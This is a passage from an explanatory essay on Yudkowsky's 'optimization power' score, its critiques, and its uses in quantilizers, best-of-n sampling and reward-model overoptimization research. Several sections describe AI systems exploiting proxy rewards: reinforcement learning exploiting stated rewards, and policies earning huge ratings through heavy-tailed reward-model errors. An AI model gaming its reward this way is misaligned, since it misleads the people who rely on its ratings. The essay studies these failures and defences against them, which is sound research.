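Additivity does single out a logarithm under different assumptions. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* requires the utility of drinking coffee and eating a croissant to equal the utility of the coffee plus the utility of the croissant given the coffee, minus a constant. It also requires more probable events to have higher utility. Together with the assumption that utility depends only on probability, these conditions imply:

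utility = α × log(probability) + β

Even here, the unit α and the zero point β are still arbitrary. The result also doesn't help with choosing k, where a utility function is given in advance and need not follow the probabilities.

MacDermott's later work with other colleagues, on maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), comes close to Garrabrant's idea. For a single decision, MEG equals the reversed version of Garrabrant's measure with random choice as the default, except that it doesn't give a negative value to agents that do worse than chance. The mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.6, and the smallest divergence from random choice that achieves this is 0.28 bits, which is its MEG. MEG measures how strongly an agent's behaviour supports the hypothesis that it has a goal, which gives it the clear use that the 2023 post lacked. This evidence comes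 from the agent's whole pattern of choices, so it matters less that single outcomes have no scores to average.

Researchers haven't settled on one measure since. In October 2025, Dovetail's wiki page *Optimization* reported no agreement on what optimization is, either formally or intuitively. It listed bits, expected utility, robustness, and "retargetability" (how easily an optimizer can take on a different goal) as measures of strength.

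## Does the score measure ability, effort or difficulty?

Critics have found cases in which a system gets a high optimization score without being clever, working hard or solving a hard problem, and others in which the score is low despite all of these. The term "optimization power" may lead people to assume that a high score implies any of the three.

### Effort

Tim Tyler complained under *Optimization* that if a measure of power leaves out time, resources and the number of attempts, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. For example, opening a safe with 1,048,576 possible codes would score 20 bits whether an expert listens to the mechanism and opens it in a minute, or a clerk tries the codes in order, one per second, which may take twelve days.

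Armstrong replied in a 2012 thread, *How to measure optimisation power*, that the score already accounts for resource use indirectly, because it depends on the outcome achieved and a system that is too slow to achieve anything scores nothing. In his example, an AI will be smashed in a year if it hasn't produced anything, and it scores zero if it spends the year on an exhaustive search that doesn't finish. Similarly, if a guard returns to the safe after an hour, the clerk has had time to try only 3,600 codes and has about one chance in 291 of having opened it. The clerk's expected score is therefore 0.07 bits, compared with 20 for the expert.

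Tyler conceded that his objection was "largely ineffectual", but added that somebody has to specify the limits, since ten minutes of exhaustive search gets a different score from ten years of it. Armstrong accepted that an algorithm has no score by itself. The score belongs to a whole system, including its code, hardware and available power.

This answers the objection only where slowness makes the outcome worse. If the safe has to be open by the end of the month and nobody interrupts, the clerk and the expert get the same score. That is correct for a measure of outcomes, but comparing their methods requires measuring time or computation separately. To measure intelligence, Yudkowsky then proposed dividing the score by the resources used, though he admitted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008) that the division was "handwaving".

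### Difficulty

In the same exchange, Tyler cited an objection by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. In his comments under *Optimization*, Legg objected that the score ignores the structure of the search space; he didn't mention exhaustive search. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if a smooth slope leads to it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or a deceptive one.

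Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of making a list of whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 as close to zero as possible. With one number in the list, choosing 0 scores 11 bits. With a hundred, choosing 0 for all of them scores about 1,097 bits, even though the larger problem is hardly any harder, as with the printer that allows more digits.

Problems with equal scores can also differ greatly in difficulty. A commenter in the 2012 thread compared subtraction with finding values of "true" and "false" that make a logical expression true. If each problem has one correct answer among 2^256 candidates, both answers score 256 bits. A basic calculator program can do the subtraction, but no known method solves the logical problem quickly for every expression.

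One reader hoped to compare targets in different search spaces fairly by converting hard spaces into easy ones. Legg answered that sorting all the possibilities from best to worst would do this, but that anyone who had sorted them would already have solved the problem.

Yudkowsky suggested choosing a reference measure that gives more weight to the places a searcher would look first. If your lost keys could be in any of 64 places, equal weights give 6 bits for finding them. If you would look on the hall table first half the time and the keys are there, finding them scores only 1 bit. Obvious solutions then score less, but the score also depends on who is searching. Yudkowsky warned that anyone who changes the measure this way is bringing their own intelligence into the problem.

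His main reply was that difficulty, optimization power and intelligence are three different things, and that difficulty depends on the solver. A much better programmer than any human might find a chess program as easy to write as a program for the Fibonacci sequence, but that ease wouldn't change how well the chess program played. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, he adds that natural selection climbs a smooth slope in small steps, while a human can use calculus to jump ahead. He doubts that the slope has an "inherent easiness" independent of the method used to climb it.

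Legg was not persuaded, and his objection had some merit. Some problems are easy for almost any sensible method, such as choosing a hundred numbers when the best value for each is zero. The score doesn't account for this because its two inputs, a ranking and a reference measure, don't describe how the solver can get from one possibility to another.

### Ten million bits

In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Toby gave the best-known example of an easier task scoring higher than a harder one. The first task is to output ten million bits so that no two consecutive bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second task is to output ten million bits that make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. More strings qualify, so the song scores less. If 2^1,000,000 strings would do, it scores 9,000,000 bits. The first task takes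 only a few lines of code, while the second takes much more work.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because we can see a short program that solves it, and we invent that program without noticeable effort. A mind that couldn't see the pattern might struggle over every bit, and might also find it very easy to sing MP3s. The first task would be harder for someone who could only submit random strings to a black box, because fewer strings would succeed.

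A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence* objected that the black box changes the problem. If the box graded each attempt instead of only accepting or rejecting it, the identical bits would again be much easier than the song.

Suppose the box reports how many neighbouring pairs of bits match. A solver can start with any string and, at each position in turn, flip all the bits after it, keeping the change if the number of matches rises. This takes at most about ten million attempts. If the box only accepts or rejects strings, random guessing takes about 2^9,999,999 attempts on average. The final string scores 9,999,999 bits in both cases. The objection is therefore correct about difficulty, but it supports Yudkowsky's claim that difficulty and the score are different quantities.

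### Impressiveness

Yudkowsky thought we should build the human notion of "impressiveness" from the simpler notion of optimization. This would require facts about how people narrow down a search and at what level they approach a problem.

Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. People count its programmers' work once, but the program has to find good moves again in every game. If each win scores 10 bits, a thousand wins add up to 10,000 bits, although an observer may be no more impressed by them than by the writing of the program. Yudkowsky argued that we should compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, not with its programmers. Starting the program takes almost no effort, but the program still optimizes.

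For easy search spaces, *Economic Definition of Intelligence* suggests asking how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches them. This works well for a string of ten million identical bits. If a 200-bit program can print the string, random bits would produce that program about once in 2^200 attempts, so finding it scores about 200 bits instead of 9,999,999.

Program length works less well for Toby's follow-up question about a large travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Suppose the answer is ten million bits long and only two strings are correct, so it scores the same as the identical bits. Once the map is given, a program that tries every route is also short, but for so many cities it would run far longer than the age of the universe. Program length alone doesn't explain why solving this problem is more impressive. A measure of impressiveness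 must also account for running time, which brings back the question of effort.

### Means and knowledge

Armstrong pointed out that an idiot king scores higher than a brilliant peasant, and that a naive search program running across the whole internet scores higher than a much better program on Colossus, an early computer. He didn't consider this a flaw in the score, because he wanted to know how powerful a system actually is, not how powerful it could be in other circumstances.

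One of his readers instead wanted a measure of the optimizer alone, without its surroundings. The reader thought it clearer to call an optimizer potentially dangerous, given a suitable environment, than to say that its power changes with the environment. Another commenter described a vastly intelligent AI that has sensors but no way to affect the world. A third imagined two identical computers buried on the Moon, only one of which has enough energy nearby to get itself out.

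Using random actions as the baseline, as in the earlier example of the AI in a sealed box, removes much of the king's advantage. If a quarter of the decrees he might issue would fill his treasury, filling it scores only 2 bits. If one in a thousand of the peasant's possible plans would save a failing farm, saving it scores about 10 bits.

This baseline doesn't separate skill from knowledge, however. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now achieve more than Einstein because he can think of an action that wouldn't occur to Einstein, not because he has more status or strength. If the password has ten random characters from a set of 64, the chance of typing it at random is 1 in 2^60, so getting the money scores about 60 bits against random typing. To isolate the idiot's intelligence,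 we would have to compare him with other people who know the password. Most of them would also get the money, so his score would be close to zero.

### Easy and impossible goals

The score is also a poor guide to ability when even the best outcome is likely to happen by chance. An agent that only wants a certain coin not to land heads can't score more than about 1 bit, even if it builds a Dyson sphere to make sure. Armstrong raised the reverse problem in the 2012 thread. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he didn't think we should fear such an AI.

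A reader replied that in such cases the problem leaves little to gain. Suppose solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The score correctly measures how rare the better solution is, but not how much more it is worth.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons. One gives you the best world according to your utility function, and the other gives you a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly higher if we count all possible worlds. The same commenter hesitated to say that someone who is maximally happy watching television all day has a lot of optimization power.

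The choice of baseline largely resolves these two cases. If you would otherwise press a button at random, the best world has a default probability of one half, so getting it scores 1 bit and getting the taco scores 0. Whoever built a button that can produce the best possible world deserves most of the credit for that world. The television watcher's score is low if the day would probably have turned out the same anyway.

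Changing the baseline doesn't help with the coin, because nothing can be better than certain success. We would have to see what the agent does with other goals. We can do this if the agent is "retargetable", which commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* use to mean that it has a clear procedure for replacing its utility function. An agent that can build a Dyson sphere would presumably do well at many other tasks, but a device that can only remove coins would not.

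Several people suggested averaging over many tasks. The reader who compared a program that climbs one hill with one that finds the highest peak in a range proposed testing both on a class of landscapes, where the hill-climber would get stuck on lower peaks and have a lower average. A commenter in the 2012 thread recommended a formal definition of universal intelligence that averages an agent's performance over environments generated by random programs. Nobody can compute that average exactly, and it requires a prior over environments. A practical test has to use a limited set of tasks, so its result depends on which tasks the tester includes.

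### Opposition

Armstrong also imagined a system that wants to compose a brilliant sonnet and an otherwise identical system that wants to compose one while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. He thought the second was plausibly more dangerous, although it scores lower. One reader was confused because a sonnet in Andromeda is a smaller target and should take more optimization. Composing one there would score higher, but a system that can't reach Andromeda doesn't achieve that outcome and so doesn't get the higher score.

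To measure danger, Armstrong considered an "opposed" score, the score a system gets when humans are trying to stop it. He noticed that a powerful system with a nearly impossible goal would still score very low, and suggested that the difference between the ordinary and opposed scores might be a better measure. The eight-outcome example shows what this difference can and can't reveal, if we use the same default distribution for both scores:

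| System | Result without opposition | Result with opposition | Difference in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily stopped | X7 (3 bits) | X0 (0 bits) | 3 |
| Hard to stop | X7 (3 bits) | X6 (2 bits) | 1 |
| Impossible to stop | X7 (3 bits) | X7 (3 bits) | 0 |
| Unable to achieve anything | X0 (0 bits) | X0 (0 bits) | 0 |

The difference between the scores with and without opposition is the same for an unstoppable system and a useless one, so we need both scores to tell them apart. Neither score shows the danger from the system that wants to reach Andromeda, because it fails either way. Its attempts might still do great harm, but its own ranking of outcomes doesn't include harm to anyone else.

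The default distribution has to stay the same because opposition can otherwise raise the score. Suppose guards reduce the default chance that a painting leaves a museum from 1/8 to 1/1,024. A thief who gets it out scores 3 bits if the default excludes the guards and 10 if it includes them. The higher score makes sense if we want to credit the thief for evading the guards, but it would make the guards appear to strengthen the thief.

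Another commenter in the 2012 thread proposed putting several optimizers in a room and seeing which one is left at the end, or whose goal the room then satisfies. This tests relative strength directly, but the commenter noted that it gives a useful ranking only if much stronger optimizers almost always beat weaker ones. The test may also be useless for an agent that acts alone.

### Luck and repetition

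A single result isn't a reliable guide to ability, even on an ideally chosen task. A reader of Armstrong's discussion observed that buying a lottery ticket is a bad bet even if you win. If a ticket has one chance in ten million of winning, someone who already holds it would score 23 bits for a win, but their expected score is about two millionths of a bit.

The commenter with the puzzle-solving machine called the first quantity "pressure exerted" and the second "power", and also applied the distinction to a human life. Suppose a person's actions score a trillion bits, but would average only a million if we reran history from the person's birth with seemingly irrelevant details changed. The million is a better estimate of the person's power than the trillion, which describes what happened. If we uploaded the person's brain and ran it a hundred times in copies of the same universe, the total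 score would be a hundred times as large, but the brain wouldn't be a hundred times as powerful.

This split solves the problem of repetition and reduces the influence of luck. It doesn't remove the effects of wealth, knowledge or an easy goal, since these can raise every result in the average. A person's expected score also depends on which details we would vary, and we can't rerun their life to check it.

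An average can also hide unreliability. If a machine reaches X7 from seven of eight starting states and X0 from the eighth, its expected score is 2.63 bits when each start is equally likely. The reader who brought up the lottery suggested using the worst result over a set of starting states, which would give this machine a score of 0. That is a better measure for someone who can't tolerate a single failure, but it doesn't show how well the machine usually performs.

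### What "power" should mean

Tyler asked in 2008 why Yudkowsky called the number a "power" and not a "factor". The other terms cause confusion too. The reader who admitted to thinking sloppily about power and effort used "pressure" to mean effort, roughly the number of rounds of search multiplied by the cost of each. The commenter with the puzzle-solver used "pressure" to mean the score of one result. The clerk and the expert at the safe show how far apart these quantities can be:

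| Quantity | Clerk | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure exerted, as the score of a successful opening | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Expected score with an hour to work | 0.07 bits | 20 bits |
| Effort, in time spent | up to 12 days | 1 minute |
| Impressiveness to an observer | low | high |

Legg's objection does refute one of Yudkowsky's claims. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky introduces the calculation as a way "to quantify the power of a mind". Legg replied that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. The coin agent is also a counterexample, because it is extremely capable but scores less than 1 bit.

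The raw score can also fail both tests that Yudkowsky sets for a measure of intelligence in *Economic Definition of Intelligence*. He wants the measure to give a high value to something that can build a Dyson sphere, but not to something that has hands and wants a wooden wagon yet can't make one. However, he had already distinguished intelligence from optimization power.

These objections don't refute the score as a measure of how improbable an equally good outcome would have been. Tyler's complaint about exhaustive search and the cases of the king and the password show only that "power" doesn't mean skill, just as an idiot king has more power, in the ordinary sense of the word, than a brilliant peasant.

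## What has the measure been used for?

In 2014, a LessWrong reader who wanted to study AI risk mathematically looked for a definition of optimization power. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* relates it to how fast an AI improves and to "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement, which the reader thought just as vague. If an AI starts improving twice as fast, we can't tell from these terms whether its developers are trying twice as hard or the remaining problems have become half as difficult. Yudkowsky's score is defined, but the reader objected in *What is optimization power, formally?* that it can't help identify the pace of AI development.

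The complaint is fair, because we would need a default distribution over possible AI systems to say how many bits better this year's are than last year's, and nobody has one. Bostrom's term also refers to the effort that goes into improving a system, which the score doesn't measure. One critic of Yudkowsky's measure replied that it is still a good informal concept, and better than "intelligence", if people don't take it too literally.

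The score and its relatives have been more useful in narrower settings, especially where researchers have a baseline they can sample from.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers as an alternative to AI systems that maximize expected utility. A maximizer told to make money on the stock market might crash it if its utility function doesn't account for crashes. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, this distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them. A 0.1-quantilizer would then choose from the top 10% of human behaviour, ranked by expected utility.

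If we use the trusted distribution as the reference measure, we can give each action an optimization score, as Yudkowsky did for plans. An action in the top fraction q has a tail mass of at most q, so:

score of any action the quantilizer picks ≥ log₂(1 ÷ q)

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore normally scores at least 3.32 bits. If actions vary continuously, it averages 4.76 bits, 1.44 above that minimum, because it draws at random within the top tenth. A quantilizer's score can fall below the minimum when a single common action straddles the cutoff. With eight equally likely actions and q = 0.2, for example, it sometimes picks the second best, which scores only 2 bits instead of 2.32.

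The number is useful because it also limits harm. The quantilizer discards the worst actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Multiplying each action's probability by the harm it does, and adding up, gives:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the trusted distribution ÷ q

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. A guaranteed score of b bits allows up to 2ᵇ times the expected harm, so each extra bit doubles the limit.

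Suppose there are a billion equally likely actions. The one with the highest expected utility does a billion units of harm that nobody thought to include in the utility function, and the rest are harmless. On average, an action drawn from the trusted distribution does 1 unit of harm, and one chosen by a 0.01-quantilizer does 100. A maximizer does a billion. The designer doesn't need to know which action is dangerous. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

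The limit assumes that actions have no unlisted benefits to offset their unlisted harms. Suppose that X0 in the eight-outcome example brings an unlisted benefit of 70, while each of the other outcomes does an unlisted harm of 10. The default average is zero, but a 1/4-quantilizer picks only X6 or X7, so it always does 10 units of harm. Carey (2019) showed in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that a weaker guarantee holds if the unlisted benefits have a known maximum. If they have no maximum, quantilizing no longer gives the best guarantee.

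Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differs from the real aim. In one, a hopping robot should move forward without falling, but the stated reward is for leaning forward. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that imitated only the human demonstrations with the highest stated reward. They did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which exploited the stated reward in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, driving and video pinball, even though pinball was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that a trained network only approximates a quantilizer, so its results can fall short of the guarantee.

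MIRI mentions a further weakness, which arises when a quantilizer makes repeated decisions. Suppose a sequence of 20 actions would cause a disaster. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each action separately can make that sequence up to 10^20 times as likely as it was by default. Treating the whole sequence as one action reduces this limit to 10 times, but requires a trusted distribution over whole sequences.

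The wiki page *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A participant in a comment exchange on a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantilizer an open problem.

### The best of n samples

A simpler method is already common with language models. The model generates n responses to a prompt, a second model called a reward model rates them, and the user gets the one with the highest rating. The baseline is the language model's distribution of responses, and the reward model provides the ranking.

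We can calculate the average optimization score exactly if no two responses tie. The tail mass t of a random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so −ln t exceeds any number s with probability e^(−s). The lifetimes of light bulbs follow the same distribution if they fail at a constant rate, with an average lifetime of 1. The score of the best of n responses then corresponds to the time until the last of n bulbs burns out. The first failure takes 1/n on average, the next takes another 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which takes another 1. Therefore:

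average score = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

This sum is the harmonic number H_n. It is the average score in nats, which use natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts it to bits. For n = 16, the average is 3.38 nats, or 4.88 bits.

Researchers usually report a different number, the KL divergence of the selected responses from the model's ordinary ones:

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

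Selection multiplies the probability of a response with tail mass t by n(1 − t)^(n−1), the same expression as the likelihood of N in the earlier test for an optimizer. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses. The average of ln(1 − t) for the best of n is −1/n, which gives the formula. For n = 16, the divergence is 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits, a little over half the average score.

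The two numbers differ because selection makes no response more than 16 times as likely, so none can add more than log₂ 16 = 4 bits to the average that makes up the KL divergence. The score has no such limit. A one-in-a-million response scores 20 bits, even though selection made it only 16 times as likely. The average score therefore includes luck that the KL divergence leaves out, such as the 1.44 bits that a single random draw scores on average. As n grows from 1, the gap rises from 1.44 bits towards about 2.28.

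A quantilizer with q = 1/16 has the same limit on how much more likely any response can become:

| Method | Lowest possible score | Average score | KL divergence in bits | Greatest increase in any response's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 0 | 1.44 | 0 | none |
| Best of 16 | 0 | 4.88 | 2.65 | 16 times |
| 1/16-quantilizer | 4 | 5.44 | 4 | 16 times |

The best of 16 samples falls outside the top sixteenth about 36% of the time, while the quantilizer's choice never does. Best-of-n is therefore a practical approximation to a quantilizer, with the same limit on harm but a lower average score.

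The KL formula also assumes that responses don't tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. For example, if a model has just two equally likely responses, the best of 16 is almost always the better one, so the KL divergence is almost exactly 1 bit, although the formula gives 2.65.

### How much optimization can a reward model stand?

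A reward model is trained on people's judgments and reproduces them imperfectly, so selecting strongly for high ratings may favour responses that it overrates. Researchers studying this problem usually measure the strength of selection with KL divergence.

The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers replaced them with the judgments of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of responses. They then optimized responses for a proxy's ratings and scored those responses with the gold model.

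The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the results fit two formulas:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy, among other things. In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting value at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still fit when they tested it with n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). At n = 60,000, the harmonic formula gives an average optimization score of about 16.7 bits, for the proxy's ranking only. The KL divergence doesn't depend on a ranking, so it can serve as a common scale for both rewards.

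The paper also uses "optimization power" for the amount of selection applied. If the proxy's rating is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, this power is divided between the reward and the noise in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy's rating is a gain in the gold reward. But under these assumptions, whatever the variances, the gold reward would never fall, so this kind of noise can't explain the decline. The researchers attribute it mainly to the proxy's inaccurate ratings of responses unlike those it was trained on.

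They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or decline. Changes that have nothing to do with reward, such as always using British spelling, also raise a model's KL divergence. Garrabrant's measure would exclude such changes, because it counts only the smallest divergence that would produce an equally good result. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers compared them by the proxy's rating instead.

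*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also works for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It replaced the gold reward with how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) connects best-of-n to the theoretical ideal, which reweights responses exponentially by reward, as in the reversed version of Garrabrant's measure. Its method approximates this ideal by drawing n responses and choosing one at random, with better responses more likely to be chosen. The divergence between the method's output distribution and the ideal shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the ideal multiplies the odds of the best response relative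 to the worst by e² (about 7.4), 16 draws are enough to bring the divergence down to about 0.12 bits or less.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. They assume that the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence in nats, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then:

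gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

The part with K explains the square root in the earlier formulas. Raising the average of a normal distribution by s standard deviations requires a divergence of at least s²/2 nats, so 2 nats can raise it by at most two standard deviations and 8 nats by at most four. The part with M sets a limit that further optimization cannot exceed. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow like ln(pM). By that rule, doubling the number of comparisons justifies about one more bit of divergence.

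They tested the effect of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward at any n up to 8,192. This peak rose roughly in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, that relationship accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M.

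However, log M without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of M, so the data for the smallest proxy can't be used to choose between them. The square root did fit the larger proxies better when the comparisons contained no noise. The study gives strong evidence that extra data has sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. It leaves tests with human judges and fully trained models to future work.

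The assumption of normal distributions matters too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution, some policies get arbitrarily high ratings while being no more useful than the original model. Penalizing KL divergence doesn't prevent this.

Suppose the original model gives a useless response with probability 2^−100, and the reward model overrates it by a trillion. A policy that gives this response once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves like the original, raises the average rating by a billion. Yet its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.09 bits, and its average optimization score rises by about 0.1. If the errors were normally distributed, a response that rare would be overrated by only 11 or 12 standard deviations, and the same policy would raise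 the average rating by about 0.01 standard deviations.

In this example, the policy has made one response about 2^90 times as likely. A KL budget allows this because it limits only an average, whereas a quantilizer with q = 1/2 can at most double the probability of any response. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't provide the quantilizer's guarantee about harm.

### Comparing goals

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, used the score in 2020 to ask whether an AI system serves some goals better than others. His example is an AI that faithfully tries to do whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asks. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. If the AI is much better at making money than at serving his other goals, he may give it a lot of power to do that, either by choice or because competitors force him to.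 His other values may then lose out.

To compare such different goals, Hubinger needed a common unit. In *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, he first writes Yudkowsky's score for a single action and then extends it to a whole system by finding the quantilizer that does equally well:

score of a system = −log₂ q, where a q-quantilizer achieves the same expected utility

The post asks for the smallest q whose quantilizer does at least as well as the system. But smaller fractions give better quantilizers, so the definition makes sense only with the largest such q. With that correction, the eight-outcome example gives:

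| Result | Expected utility | Matching q | Hubinger's score | Original expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X7 for certain | 7 | 1/8 | 3 | 3 |
| X6 for certain | 6 | 3/8 | 1.42 | 2 |
| X4 or X7, evenly | 5.5 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| X4 for certain | 4 | 7/8 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Default | 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |

For example, a guaranteed X6 matches a 3/8-quantilizer, because the average utility of X5, X6 and X7 is 6. Like Garrabrant's measure, this version ranks the gamble below X6 and gives the default 0 bits, but it requires utilities, not just a ranking.

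Hubinger then calculates the system's score for each goal in some set and takes the standard deviation. A small spread means the system serves all the goals about equally well. He connects this to the "strategy-stealing assumption", which is roughly that people with good values can gain influence by the same strategies as anyone else. That assumption is less plausible if AI systems are much better at pursuing some values than others.

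If a system scores 20 bits for profit and 5 for the general good, the standard deviation is 7.5 bits, while scores of 12 and 13 give 0.5. But a useless system that scores 0 for every goal has a standard deviation of 0, so one has to look at the scores as well. Goals also differ in their highest possible scores, so a system that perfectly achieves both a one-in-a-million goal and a fifty-fifty goal has a standard deviation of about 9.5 bits. Hubinger recognizes that goals that rank many outcomes equally cause problems, and he suggests requiring that a smaller q always give a better quantilizer. That requirement excludes every goal with only two ranks, success and failure.

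Hubinger suggests using a universal prior for the baseline. This prior favours simple policies, just as the Solomonoff prior favours simple outcomes, so a system gets a high score if only complicated policies would do as well. One reader pointed out that even a policy trillions of pages long could count as simple. If someone in a very simple universe wrote it down in a prominent place, a short program could describe it by pointing to that place. A universal prior also can't be computed exactly, so measuring a real system would require a substitute.

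Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, commented that Yudkowsky's score with a universal prior is essentially the same as one version of her own measure of "goal-directed intelligence". That version ignores limits on computation, and the match holds for a fixed utility function and prior.

She also recommended correcting for how complicated each goal is. Suppose one goal takes 100 bits to describe and another takes 1,000, and a system pursues both equally well by the same method. A program that pursues a goal usually has to contain a description of it, so successful policies for the complicated goal are about 2^900 times rarer under the universal prior. The system therefore scores about 900 bits more for the complicated goal, although it is no better at pursuing that goal. Hubinger agreed that a correction was a good idea. Another reader asked whether the correction meant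 adding the length of the goal's description to the score, but in this example we have to subtract it to make the two scores equal.
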